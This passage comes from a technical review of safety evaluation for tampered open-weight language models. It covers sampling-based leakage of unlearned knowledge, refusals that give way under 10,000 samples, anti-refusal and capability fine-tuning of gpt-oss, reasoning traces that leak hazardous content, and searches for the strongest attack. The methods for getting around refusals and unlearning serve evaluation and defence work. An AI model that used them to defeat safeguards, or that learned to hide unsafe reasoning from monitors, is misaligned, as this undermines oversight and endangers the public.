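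### What greedy decoding missed in earlier tests

In *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*, Huang and colleagues (2023) made an early case for varying these settings. They showed that changing the decoding settings, without changing the weights, could be enough to make open chat models comply with harmful requests.

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, traced one failure of greedy decoding token by token. They gave Pythia 12B, a pretrained model with no safeguard, the first 50 tokens of a text from its training data and checked whether it would write the next 50. The greedy reply matched the original for 36 tokens. The correct next token ranked second, so greedy decoding chose a different one. Had the model produced the correct token there, every later token of the original would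 have ranked first. When the model instead sampled from its 40 most probable tokens at each step, it had a 16.2% chance of reproducing all 50 tokens.

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, used repeated sampling to test safeguards. One of their models was a version of Llama-2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Its greedy replies suggested that the unlearning had worked. Scholten and colleagues then sampled replies to each question, counted those containing the answer's keyword, and calculated an upper confidence limit on the probability that the next reply would contain it. The limit was above 10% for 38% of the questions.

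An upper limit on the leak rate can be well above the estimated rate simply because the sample is small. At 95% confidence, 28 replies with no leaks still give an upper limit of about 10%. If the test used 1,024 replies per question, as the other tests did, a 10% limit would mean more than 80 replies had leaked, which would be much stronger evidence of leakage.

They also found that, for two older unlearning methods tested on questions about invented authors, the average score across samples was about the same as the greedy score. But on harmful requests to three ordinary chat and pretrained models, sampled replies were more toxic on average than greedy ones. Nobody had tampered with any of these models.

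### The chance of at least one success

If each sampled reply independently has probability *p* of containing the answer, the chance that at least one of *k* replies contains it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. When *p* is 2%, the chance is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%, for 50 replies and 87% for 100. It takes 149 replies to reach 95%.

This calculation has to be done separately for each question. An average of 2% could come from a model that has a 2% chance of answering each question correctly, or from one that always answers 2% of the questions correctly and never the rest. After 100 samples, the first model would have answered about 87% of the questions correctly at least once, and the second would still be at 2%.

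### Leak@k

*Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) bases a test of unlearning on this calculation. Its metric, also called leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing reply among *k* samples, averaged over the questions. When each reply is scored only as a leak or not, leak@k is the average chance of at least one leak in *k* tries.

They draw 200 replies to each question. If *c* of them leak, the chance that a random group of *k* contains at least one leak is

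1 − C(200 − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(200, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Four leaks in 200 replies give 69% for *k* = 50. This is higher than the 64% above because the true probability is now unknown, and putting the observed 2% into the simpler formula would give results that are too low on average. A tester could also draw just 50 replies and record whether any leaked, but that result would vary more from one run to the next. For graded scores, Reisizadeh and colleagues apply the same formula at every possible threshold and combine the results.

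Scholten and colleagues measured the leakage of individual replies, mostly through averages and confidence limits. Leak@k measures how the risk of leakage grows as someone keeps asking, and it relies less on matching words. Scholten and colleagues scored the invented-author questions with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap. Reisizadeh and colleagues show that a reply naming the wrong literary genre can score 0.8 out of 1 on ROUGE-L because the rest of the sentence matches. Reisizadeh and colleagues used a second language model to judge whether each reply implied the correct answer.

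Most of their detailed results come from TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions about 200 invented authors. They used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct models that had learned all the authors and then unlearned 20 of them, which gave 400 test questions. They also tested Llama-2-7B models on 100 questions about BBC news articles and Zephyr-7B models on WMDP biology. The values of *k* doubled from 1 to 128, and the main settings for temperature and top-p were 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1.0. None of the models had undergone a tampering attack.

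The next table gives the percentage of TOFU questions on which a model revealed the answer. The sampled results use a temperature and top-p of one. The retrained model was never trained on text about the 20 authors. GradDiff makes the unwanted answers less likely while training on text to keep. BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO, gives forgetting priority over keeping other knowledge. NPO+ENT adds a penalty on varied output, proposed by Scholten and colleagues, to NPO.

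| Model | Greedy | 1 sample | 16 samples | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 34.3 | 28.8 | 72.3 | 88.6 |
| GradDiff | 29.5 | 26.1 | 65.3 | 83.5 |
| NPO+ENT | 25.2 | 24.6 | 58.9 | 76.4 |
| NPO | 19.0 | 20.6 | 55.8 | 74.5 |
| BLUR-NPO | 9.5 | 10.9 | 37.3 | 55.2 |
| Retrained without the authors | 8.3 | 16.9 | 44.7 | 62.2 |

NPO's leak rate rises from 19.0% with greedy decoding to 74.5% with 128 samples. Almost all of that increase comes from drawing many replies, because a single sampled reply leaks about as often as the greedy one. Although greedy decoding gave roughly the right average for this model, it did not reliably show which questions were safe. NPO revealed nothing under greedy decoding on 81% of the questions, but sampled replies to those questions leaked 10.7% of the time. On the other 19%, the leak rate fell from 100% with greedy decoding to 62.4% with sampling.

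Some questions also leaked often and others almost never. If every question had the same 20.6% chance of leaking per sample, NPO would have reached 97% after 16 samples, but it reached only 55.8%.

Sampling settings strongly affected these scores. Leakage stayed nearly constant as *k* grew when top-p was 0.2, even at a temperature of one, but rose when top-p was one, even at a temperature of 0.2. The dough example suggests that this is because a low top-p removes every alternative to a reasonably confident first choice. Anyone who runs an open-weight model sets both values, so a developer can't rely on cautious defaults. The same objection applies to a second defense from Scholten and colleagues, which sets the temperature to zero when the model is confident.

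### Correct answers from a model that never saw them

The retrained model gives the correct answer to 62.2% of the questions at least once in 128 samples. It had no access to the biographies, so it must be guessing. Many of the questions are about details such as an author's genre, and a model that names enough genres will include the right one. On a news question about which number will replace bus route 666 to Hel in Poland, a retrained model that had not seen the article gave the correct answer, 669, in one of 64 samples.

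Recovery should therefore use the retrained model's score as its floor instead of the 25% used for four-option questions. NPO's recovery is then (19.0 − 8.3) ÷ (34.3 − 8.3), or 41%, under greedy decoding and (74.5 − 62.2) ÷ (88.6 − 62.2), or 47%, with 128 samples.

| Method | Recovery, greedy | Recovery, 128 samples |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 82% | 81% |
| NPO+ENT | 65% | 54% |
| NPO | 41% | 47% |
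| BLUR-NPO | 5% | −27% |

Each figure has a standard error of very roughly 10 points, so the two columns may not differ for the first three methods. Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that existing unlearning methods leave only an illusion of forgetting. The data support this for GradDiff and probably for NPO, but this was already clear from the greedy scores. The rise for BLUR-NPO, from 9.5% to 55.2%, is large but smaller than the rise for a model with nothing to forget.

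Still, a total can hide real leaks on particular questions. In the published comparison, the NPO model produced the full name of an invented author within 128 samples when asked for it, and the retrained model did not. A name is much harder to guess than a genre. Comparing the two models question by question would separate such leaks from lucky guesses.

Reisizadeh and colleagues also propose an unlearning method, RULE, which repeatedly samples the model during training and adds any leaking replies to the material to be forgotten. A version based on GradDiff revealed 4.1% of the answers within 128 samples, compared with 62.2% for the retrained model, so RULE apparently taught the model to avoid the right answers rather than forget them. A fine-tuning attack might undo the avoidance, but they did not try one.

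### Repeated guesses at multiple-choice questions

Counting a question as correct if any attempt succeeds also inflates multiple-choice scores, as it did in the prompt search of Rybak and colleagues. Random guessing among four options has a 76% chance (1 − 0.75^5) of finding the right answer at least once in five tries, and a 99% chance in 16.

This makes the leak@k results on WMDP's listed options hard to use. Reisizadeh and colleagues tested only RMU and NPO on them and reported the scores by *k* in charts. RMU's score rose with *k* when they allowed enough randomness, while NPO's stayed at 26%. A model with no knowledge would also score higher as *k* rose if it varied its guesses. NPO's score may have stayed flat because it always chose the same letter. Reisizadeh and colleagues attribute the flat score to unlearning so aggressive that it disrupted the choice of an answer. When they added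 a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", NPO chose it on 94.2% of the questions and RMU on 62.5%.

A second version of the test is more informative. The model answered in its own words without seeing the options, and OpenAI's o3-mini compared each reply with the correct answer. RMU leaked more as *k* grew with temperature and top-p at 1, but hardly at all with both at 0.2. NPO produced gibberish and scored zero. This version also needs a baseline, because the judge gave partial credit for relevant facts that did not directly support the answer, and a model could produce some of those by chance. The filtered-data models of O'Brien and colleagues would be a reasonable comparison, since their training data excluded most of the hazardous papers.

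### When one success should count

Hayes and colleagues argue that a success in any sample should count because an attacker can often check the results. Someone trying to extract a credit card number can test each candidate, so the right number is as useful on the fiftieth try as on the first. Similarly, in some cybersecurity tasks, an attacker can run a program on a test machine to see whether it works. In these cases, the number of samples should reflect how many the attacker could generate and check.

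Answers to many hazardous questions are hard to check. A person who gets 100 conflicting answers to a question about a virus, one of them correct, may need a laboratory to find out which it is. On a four-option question, sampling until every option has appeared leaves the attacker with the same four candidates they started with.

Average accuracy is the fairer measure for a user who asks once and trusts the reply. Majority vote, which takes the most common answer across many samples, suits an attacker who can ask repeatedly but can't check the answers. Suppose a model's average accuracy on a question is 40%, and it gives each of the three wrong options 20% of the time. A majority vote over a large sample will almost always be right. If the model instead gives the right option 30% of the time and one particular wrong option 50% of the time, the vote will almost always be wrong, although a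 metric that requires only one correct sample would still count the question as correct.

Answer length also matters. According to *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, the probability-based approach should miss fewer memorized passages than greedy decoding.

That work (2025) treats greedy decoding as the special case in which the model may sample only its most probable token. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a rule that counts a passage as extracted if the model would produce it with a probability of at least 0.001 per try. This is a strict standard for a 50-token passage, because a model that had never seen the text would almost never write it word for word, but it would be meaningless for a single letter. A tester can calculate the probability of an exact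 passage without drawing any samples, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, but this leaves out all correct answers that are worded differently.

### Refusals over 10,000 samples

Repeated sampling has an even larger effect on refusal tests. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT to five chat models with ordinary safety training and no tampering. They compared one greedy reply per request with 10,000 sampled at a temperature of one. The share of requests with at least one harmful reply rose from 1.6% to 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 1.6% to 63.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 1.0% to 27.1% for Phi-4.

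An attacker can easily tell a refusal from an answer, so counting a request as a success if any sample succeeds seems fair here, at least as a measure of willingness. But more samples also give the automated judge more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly marked one harmless reply in 10,000 as harmful, a model that always refused would have a 63% chance of at least one "harmful" reply in 10,000 samples of a request. The large differences between models suggest that false alarms don't explain all of the recorded successes, though they could explain some.

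To avoid drawing so many samples, Angell and colleagues changed a model's internal activations to produce a less safe copy, sampled from the copy and corrected for the difference. Suppose the copy gives a certain harmful reply a probability of 20% and the original gives it 0.01%. Each appearance of that reply counts as 0.01 ÷ 20, or 0.0005, of a harmful reply. Harmless replies count as zero, and the average over all the samples estimates the original model's rate of harmful replies. The method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

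For an open-weight model, making that copy is itself a form of tampering. An attacker who can make it would use it instead of querying the original 10,000 times. The estimates for the original are therefore more useful for predicting what ordinary users will encounter than for estimating the worst case.

### Decoding in the RepNoise retest

Qi and colleagues tested the RepNoise safeguard against fine-tuning attacks. The original RepNoise code used greedy decoding and kept the training examples in a fixed order, so repeating an attack gave the same result each time. Qi and colleagues first shuffled the examples, leaving the rest of the code unchanged, and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most harmful of the five RepNoise models scored almost as high as the attacked model with no safeguard. Decoding was still greedy, so sampling did not contribute to this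 result.

They then repeated the attacks with their own code, built on a widely used fine-tuning program from Hugging Face. The attacks succeeded more consistently, and the RepNoise model became as vulnerable as the undefended one. In the main text, they attribute the change to the program and say the two sets of tests differed "solely" in the fine-tuning trainer, but they also refer readers to an appendix for other differences.

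That appendix, E.1.3, lists a change in decoding. The new code sampled the attacked models' replies with a temperature of 0.9 and a top-p of 0.6. It also changed the training objective. The original code trained the model to predict the prompt, the reply and the padding tokens that fill out short examples, while the new code trained it only on the reply. The change in objective is arguably part of the training, but the change in decoding is not, because it affects how the model answers after the attack has finished.

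The comparison therefore can't show how much of the higher harmfulness came from better fine-tuning and how much from sampling. I suspect sampling contributed little. With a top-p of 0.6, only one token can be chosen whenever the most likely token has a probability of at least 0.6, and nothing indicates that Qi and colleagues kept the worst of several replies. Sampling would also tend to add variation between runs, yet the new results were more consistent. But Scholten and colleagues' chat models gave more toxic replies with sampling than with greedy decoding, so sampling may have had some effect.

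None of this changes the conclusion that RepNoise failed. In tests with the new code, the defended and undefended models were equally vulnerable under the same decoding settings, and the shuffled attacks had already broken the safeguard under greedy decoding. Only the claim about the trainer is in doubt. A tester could settle it without further training by scoring the attacked models from both programs, each with greedy decoding and with sampling.

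Qi and colleagues changed the program in the same way when they attacked TAR. That comparison is cleaner because letter-probability scores don't depend on temperature or top-p.

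## Reasoning before the answer: gpt-oss and other reasoning models

Reasoning models write a chain of thought, also called a reasoning trace, before giving a final answer. The trace is often thousands of tokens long, and special markers separate it from the answer. A tester can lengthen or shorten the trace, try to suppress it, or score it along with the answer. The main test of a reasoning model after tampering is OpenAI's study of its open-weight model gpt-oss, and that study used only the highest reasoning setting. The experiments that turn reasoning on and off used models that nobody had tampered with.

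### Why reasoning can raise or lower a score

Reasoning helps when a model has learned the parts of an answer but not the answer itself. For example, a model may have learned that water at 70°C kills yeast and that live yeast makes dough rise, but never have seen text about mixing bread dough with water that hot. If asked what happens to such dough, it can write down both facts and then easily conclude that the dough will hardly rise. Reasoning can also help a model rule out options on a multiple-choice test. Eliminating two wrong options out of four raises the chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 50%.

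But a long reasoning trace requires coherent writing, which tampering may have damaged. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes ten steps correctly about 90% of the time. At 95% per step, that falls to 60%. The trace can also end in a refusal, because some models have learned to consider safety rules while they reason and may decide partway through that a request is harmful.

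Letter-probability scoring at the first token misses all of these effects because it takes the answer before the model has reasoned. It suits gpt-oss especially badly because the model's chat format puts reasoning and final answers in separate channels, so a reply normally opens with a channel marker, not a letter. A tester could instead compare the letter probabilities after the model finishes its reasoning trace. The score would then include the effect of reasoning but vary with the sampled trace.

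### Reasoning effort before tampering

Users of gpt-oss choose low, medium or high reasoning effort with a phrase in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the conversation. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives scores at all three levels for the released models. These are the percentages for the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, without tools or tampering:

| Test | Low | Medium | High |
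|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 50.4 | 80.0 | 92.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 67.1 | 73.1 | 80.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 5.2 | 8.6 | 14.9 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.9 | 88.0 | 90.0 |

High reasoning effort adds 42 points in mathematics but only 4 on MMLU. WMDP has the same four-option format as MMLU and also tests mostly knowledge, so effort might not change a WMDP score much. It could matter more in a test where the model has to find the mistake in a laboratory procedure. Both predictions are guesses, because these results don't include hazard scores at different effort levels.

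High effort also produces very long replies. The smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, averaged more than 20,000 tokens per AIME problem. A harness that stopped each reply after a few thousand tokens would cut many off before the answer and record them as parse failures.

### How OpenAI attacked its own model

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could before its release. They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could collect specialized data but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They relied mainly on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward.

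They made three altered versions:

- The anti-refusal version earned rewards for complying with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and this kind of training could leave scores on general tests such as GPQA intact.
- The biology version also learned to search the web in the middle of its reasoning. Its training data included the WMDP biology and chemistry questions, which therefore could not serve as a test afterwards. Other data consisted of laboratory protocols into which o3, one of OpenAI's closed reasoning models, had inserted errors for gpt-oss to find.
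- The cybersecurity version practiced on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to find a hidden string by exploiting a weakness in a program or system. It had a terminal and a web browser, with sites that published solutions blocked.

The study used the highest reasoning effort in both training and testing. This is sensible for a worst-case estimate, since an attacker can select it too. But the results can't show how much the attacked models depended on long reasoning, or whether a shorter trace would have raised any score.

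### Biology scores after the attack

Four internal tests measured different parts of biological work. The last column compares the fully trained biology version with o3 and three open-weight models of the time (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking).

| Test | What the model does | Expert score | Result after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Writes long answers about creating a biological threat | About 20% | Below o3, level with the open models |
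| Tacit Knowledge | Chooses answers about practical know-how | 80% | One point above o3, similar to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finds errors in published protocols | 54% | Below o3, slightly above DeepSeek |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finds errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Below o3, clearly above all three open models |

The expert scores are of two kinds. The 80% is the score of the experts' most common answers, while the 36.4% is the 80th percentile of individual experts. The 54% is also the 80th percentile according to Wallace and colleagues, but the model card lists it as the consensus score.

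o3 also ranks first on Tacit Knowledge in the model card, whereas Wallace and colleagues found the attacked gpt-oss one point ahead. The model card's results are for the release version of gpt-oss, which may explain the difference. Either way, the gap is too small to rank the two models.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four further tests. On average, the attacked models scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

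### Separating the fine-tuning from the test settings

On Gryphon Free Response, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, and after the attack it scored above the experts. Most of that rise must come from compliance, because a model cannot learn five stages of weapons development just by losing its refusals. The other three internal tests use harmless questions that the released model mostly answered, so removing refusals could affect those scores less.

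Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gains to anti-refusal training and the browsing tool. Browsing is partly a test setting, because a user can connect the unmodified model to a browser and the released gpt-oss could already use one, so the gains from browsing can't all be credited to the attack. The specialized biology data seem to have added relatively little, even on ProtocolQA, where the synthetic protocols were meant to raise scores.

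The cybersecurity results support this explanation. The original model never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The attacked model didn't try to browse on 74% of the tasks, and browsing helped it make progress on only 4%. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. In the model card, that score is 3 points below o3's.

The comparison models were tested under less favorable conditions than gpt-oss. On the internal biology tests, DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen had no browser and no malicious fine-tuning, though the testers used jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around refusals) and repeated sampling. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this underestimates what those models could do after tampering. The comparison therefore overstates gpt-oss's advance over existing open models. Because the real advance was smaller, OpenAI's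 argument that releasing gpt-oss added little risk is stronger than the scores suggest. The unequal testing would be a serious weakness if someone used the same scores to decide which open model was safest.

Nobody can calculate recovery from these results either, because OpenAI did not train a version of gpt-oss without safeguards. It filtered hazardous text from the model's training data and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. The closest comparison is o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model whose biology data was not cut this way. After anti-refusal training on both, gpt-oss did about as well as its general ability would predict, so the reduced data had no obvious effect. However, o4-mini differs from gpt-oss in other ways.

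### More attempts instead of longer reasoning

Wallace and colleagues also tested whether more computing at test time would help, by taking a majority vote over several answers to each question in Tacit Knowledge. This did not raise the score, so the model probably makes its remaining errors consistently. Simple voting needs a fixed set of options, so it can't be used on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, two other tests on which gpt-oss fell short of the experts, because they require written answers.

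For the capture-the-flag challenges, the model card reports pass@12, the share of challenges that the model solves at least once in 12 attempts, estimated from 16 runs. Counting one success seems fair here because the attacker can check whether the flag is right. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to their results to predict how the score would grow with *k* attempts:

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α)

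Here *p* is the success rate of one attempt, and α measures how independent repeated attempts are. If α is 1, the attempts are fully independent. At 0.5, 100 attempts are equivalent to only 10 independent ones. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75% on the professional set. That many attempts may be practical for someone searching public code for weaknesses, but would attract attention on a live system. The estimate depends on the curve holding far beyond the number of runs reported in the model card.

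In another method, the model proposed several next actions at each step and chose the best. Neither this nor extra training on successful solutions added more than four points. In the cyber ranges, which simulate an attack on a whole network, every model scored zero without hints.

METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed the study under a nondisclosure agreement that let OpenAI approve its report before publication. METR had asked OpenAI to plot how biology and cybersecurity scores grew with test-time compute, and to separate failures caused by refusal from failures of ability. It judged that OpenAI had done both, although it credited the company with a scaling plot for only one test. The published plots vary the number of attempts, not the length of the reasoning. Reviewers also recommended using best-of-several sampling in all the evaluations, but OpenAI declined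 because it expected little gain.

These results make it less likely that a simple change in sampling would have shown gpt-oss to be much more dangerous. They are weaker evidence about the effect of more elaborate tools. Many of the cybersecurity failures came from stopping too soon, misjudging time limits or using tools badly. Wallace and colleagues note that software that tracks progress and divides up the work has helped other models. Casper and colleagues also warn that iterative reasoning can raise a model's abilities well above those found in default tests.

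### Hazardous content in the trace

A final answer can look safe while the reasoning trace before it contains hazardous information, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can read both. OpenAI did not train gpt-oss to keep unsafe content out of its traces, because earlier research had found that such training can teach a model to hide its reasoning. A refusal from the released model therefore does not show that its trace was harmless.

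Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, measured this problem on WMDP. They applied RMU to two reasoning models derived from DeepSeek-R1, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, and had OpenAI's o3-mini sort each reasoning trace into one of four categories. A trace passed only if it was irrelevant to the question. It failed if it supplied relevant knowledge, correctly eliminated a wrong option, or indicated or analyzed the right one.

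The table gives percentages measured before any tampering attack. In the "empty trace" rows, the testers began each reply with an empty reasoning segment, a technique called ZeroThink.

| Model | Correct final answers | Traces that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, before unlearning | 61.8 | 72.5 |
| 8B, RMU | 30.7 | 19.7 |
| 8B, RMU, empty trace | 30.8 | 18.9 |
| 8B, R²MU | 30.9 | 1.0 |
| 14B, before unlearning | 75.7 | 86.5 |
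| 14B, RMU | 30.6 | 31.2 |
| 14B, RMU, empty trace | 30.8 | 27.5 |
| 14B, R²MU | 30.7 | 0.0 |

RMU brought both models' final-answer accuracy to about 31%, not far above chance, but nearly a third of the larger model's traces still failed. In one published example, the trace points toward the correct option even though unlearning appears to have worked on the final answer.

The trace scores need a baseline, which Wang and colleagues do not provide. If a model with no knowledge of biology argued for a random option, it would support the right one a quarter of the time and often reject wrong ones along the way, so the judge could fail many of its traces. The smaller RMU model's score of 19.7% is below even that quarter, presumably because much of what it wrote was irrelevant or incoherent. It is also unclear how often the traces revealed more than the answers did. For the larger model, about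 31% of traces failed and about 31% of answers were correct, and these could be largely the same questions. Comparing trace and answer question by question would show how often a revealing trace accompanied a wrong answer.

The empty trace hardly changed either score. Wang and colleagues explain that it did not reliably stop the models from reasoning about biology, and that biology answers often need little reasoning. A tester who uses this method should therefore read some replies before labeling the results "no reasoning".

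Wang and colleagues' method, R²MU, has the model generate traces from hazardous text and then disrupts its activations on those traces too. An early version reduced failed traces to 1.0% in the smaller model, but that model also scored zero on two mathematics tests and on GPQA Diamond. Its MMLU score was 45.6%, almost the same as the 46.0% under ordinary RMU, so a tester using only MMLU would have missed the loss of reasoning ability.

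The full version also trains the model to keep its original activations on worked mathematics solutions. This restored its score to 84.2% on MATH-500, one of the two mathematics tests, while failed traces stayed at 1.0%. This improvement doesn't show that the model can still reason coherently about biology. The judge passes irrelevant text, so a model that writes nonsense about viruses gets a perfect trace score. Wang and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning would bring the knowledge back. R²MU needs that test because fine-tuning on ordinary web pages undid RMU in other models.

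*REDaCT* (2026) later defined successful unlearning in a reasoning model more strictly, as also preventing the model from reconstructing forgotten information indirectly through its reasoning trace. This would cover a model that has lost an answer but can still work it out from facts it has kept.

Suppressing the reasoning trace, with no change to the weights, raised answer accuracy to the maximum in one training run reported in *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (2026). The paper notes a similar effect in R-TOFU, an earlier test of unlearning in reasoning models. Wang and colleagues found no such rise, so the effect may depend on the unlearning method or the type of question.

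### Safety scores with the thinking shortened

Refusal tests have produced mixed results on whether reasoning makes a model safer. *SafeChain* (2025) tested DeepSeek's R1 models with their default reasoning and three alternatives. ZeroThink supplied an empty reasoning trace. LessThink supplied a short fixed trace, which *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) describes as a statement that the model can answer without thinking much. MoreThink made the reasoning longer. All three made the models safer than default reasoning did, and ZeroThink had the largest effect.

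*SafeRBench* (2025) made a cleaner comparison by using Qwen-3 models, in which a user can turn thinking on or off without changing the weights. Thinking made the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, more dangerous. It lowered the risk and increased refusals in mid-sized models. It raised the risk again in the largest model, with 235 billion parameters, partly because unsafe replies became easier to act on. The largest model also has a different architecture, so size may not be the only cause. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that thinking had only a limited effect on whether reasoning models made safe decisions.

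None of these comparisons used tampered models, and tampering could change the result. Before tampering, reasoning may make a model look safer if it leads the model to consider its safety rules and refuse. Once fine-tuning has removed the refusals, the same reasoning may only make the model's answers more accurate.

The tests of tampered models described so far cannot settle this, because each used only one reasoning setting. OpenAI tested its attacked gpt-oss only at high reasoning effort, while Murphy and colleagues trained and tested their attacked Qwen3-8B only with reasoning turned off. Each attacked model could be run at another reasoning setting without further training. The testers would need to score refusals and correct answers separately, since reasoning could raise one and lower the other.

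## Choosing and reporting a worst case over many settings

Testing one attacked model with three prompt formats, with and without solved examples, and scoring each combination in two ways gives twelve hazard scores. A worst-case estimate should use the highest, but the highest of many scores is partly due to chance. That score may also come from an attack that repaired a broken model rather than one that brought back hidden knowledge. Testers therefore need rules for which settings to try, how to choose among them and what to report alongside the result.

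### What TamperBench searches and what it fixes

In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) present a toolkit that searches for the most damaging version of each attack. They used it on 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, with nine kinds of tampering. Their hazard score, StrongREJECT, measures compliance rather than hazardous knowledge.

For each model and fine-tuning attack, Hossain and colleagues used a search program to run 40 trials. Each trial fine-tuned the model with a different combination of settings, and the program used earlier results to pick promising combinations. They then discarded every attacked model that had lost more than 10% of its original accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. A model that started at 45%, for example, had to keep at least 40.5%. They reported the highest StrongREJECT score among the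 remaining models.

The limit excludes models that comply with every request but can no longer give useful answers. Without it, the most compliant version of Qwen3-8B after full fine-tuning scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59% before fine-tuning. Even with the limit, the search found an attack that raised the StrongREJECT score above 0.74 for each of the 21 models.

Most of the settings in the search belong to the attack and not to the test:

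| Setting | How TamperBench treats it |
|---|---|
| Learning rate and its schedule, number of steps (16 to 1,024), size of the LoRA weights | Searched |
| Chat template | Searched, with three options |
| Number of training examples (1,350), batch size, optimizer | Fixed |
| MMLU-Pro prompt | Fixed, with solved examples (number not stated) |
| MMLU-Pro answer extraction | Fixed text-matching rule, checked against a judge model |
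| StrongREJECT judge | GPT-4o-mini, with a second set of results from a fine-tuned Gemma model |
| Temperature and replies per request | Not stated |
| Separate questions for choosing and reporting | None described |

The chat template is the only prompt setting in the search. Hossain and colleagues included it because earlier work had found that it can change how well an attack works. But they publish the best combination of settings, not the score for each template, so readers can't tell from the published results how much the template mattered.

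A search finds the maximum only over the settings it includes. In a separate experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Hossain and colleagues ran 70 trials of a LoRA attack with 64 harmful examples, and the best scored around 0.63. Letting the search choose other optimizers did not raise the best score, but using 3,000 examples raised it to around 0.70. They did not run a search for the attack that disturbs activations instead of weights, because each run took seven to eight times as much compute as fine-tuning, so its milder results may partly reflect the lack of a search.

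The choice of judge also affects the scores. Averaged over the malicious attacks, the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.85 with GPT-4o-mini as judge and 0.76 with the Gemma model. With a safeguard called CRL, it scored 0.85 and 0.70, so CRL seems to help slightly, but only under the Gemma judge. The abstract of an earlier version, *TamperBench*, named a safeguard called Triplet as a leading defense. Triplet appears to be CRL, which trains with a "triplet" loss, and the later version concludes that it largely fails against malicious attacks. The judge might explain part of that change, though the attacks may also have changed.

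### When answer format affects the utility limit

Before any attack, the published TAR checkpoint scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. In 22% of its replies, TAR gave the text of an option without its letter, and the extraction rule marked these wrong. Hossain and colleagues attribute 8 points of the loss to this formatting failure. In their appendix, a judge model that read the whole replies raised the score from 18% to 24%, which gives a figure of 6 points. By either estimate, most of the 27-point loss came from wrong answers.

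The same kind of parse failure could distort the search for a worst case. Suppose an attack removes a model's refusals and leaves its knowledge intact, but also teaches it to name options in words. Parse failures could then lower its MMLU-Pro score by more than 10%, and the search would discard the most dangerous version it had found. This is probably rare, since the extraction rule and the judge agreed on 98.4% of the replies that Hossain and colleagues compared.

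A relative limit also becomes very tight when the starting score is low. TAR starts at 18%, so a 10% limit is only 1.8 points. Hossain and colleagues used 560 MMLU-Pro questions, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 points at that accuracy, so whether an attack on TAR stays within the limit could depend largely on chance.

Hossain and colleagues handled two other low scores well. Models trained with the safeguards CTRL and T-Vaccine scored about 8% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, and their replies often copied a solved example from the prompt, so the examples could have been causing the failure. A rerun without the examples gave 8% and 7%, so the models really were badly damaged.

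Tampering can also raise a StrongREJECT score by teaching a model to answer requests at all. Hossain and colleagues read ten outputs from a small Llama 3 model that had only been pretrained. Before the attack, nine of the ten continued the user's request instead of replying to it, so the low score at that stage was not a sign of safety. After LoRA fine-tuning, eight of the ten contained a reply.

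### Repair of a broken model

TamperBench looks for the strongest attack, whereas *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* applies one fixed attack and one test format to many unlearned models. It adds a comparison of three sets of questions. The hazardous questions come from WMDP biology and cybersecurity, the adjacent ones from MMLU's virology, college biology and computer security subjects, and the general ones from the rest of MMLU.

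TRIAGE also sorts unlearned models into four classes, but not by their answers. It measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to small changes in each weight, using hazardous text, related harmless text and general text from Wikipedia. Comparing these sensitivities before and after unlearning shows where the training changed the model most. The rules apply in this order:

| Class | Change in sensitivity after unlearning |
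|---|---|
| No-op | Below 1.5% on every kind of text |
| Globally destructive | Above 1% on general text, and at least three quarters as large there as on the more affected of the other two |
| Partially localized | Larger on hazardous text than on related harmless text |
| Collateral dominant | At least as large on related harmless text as on hazardous text |

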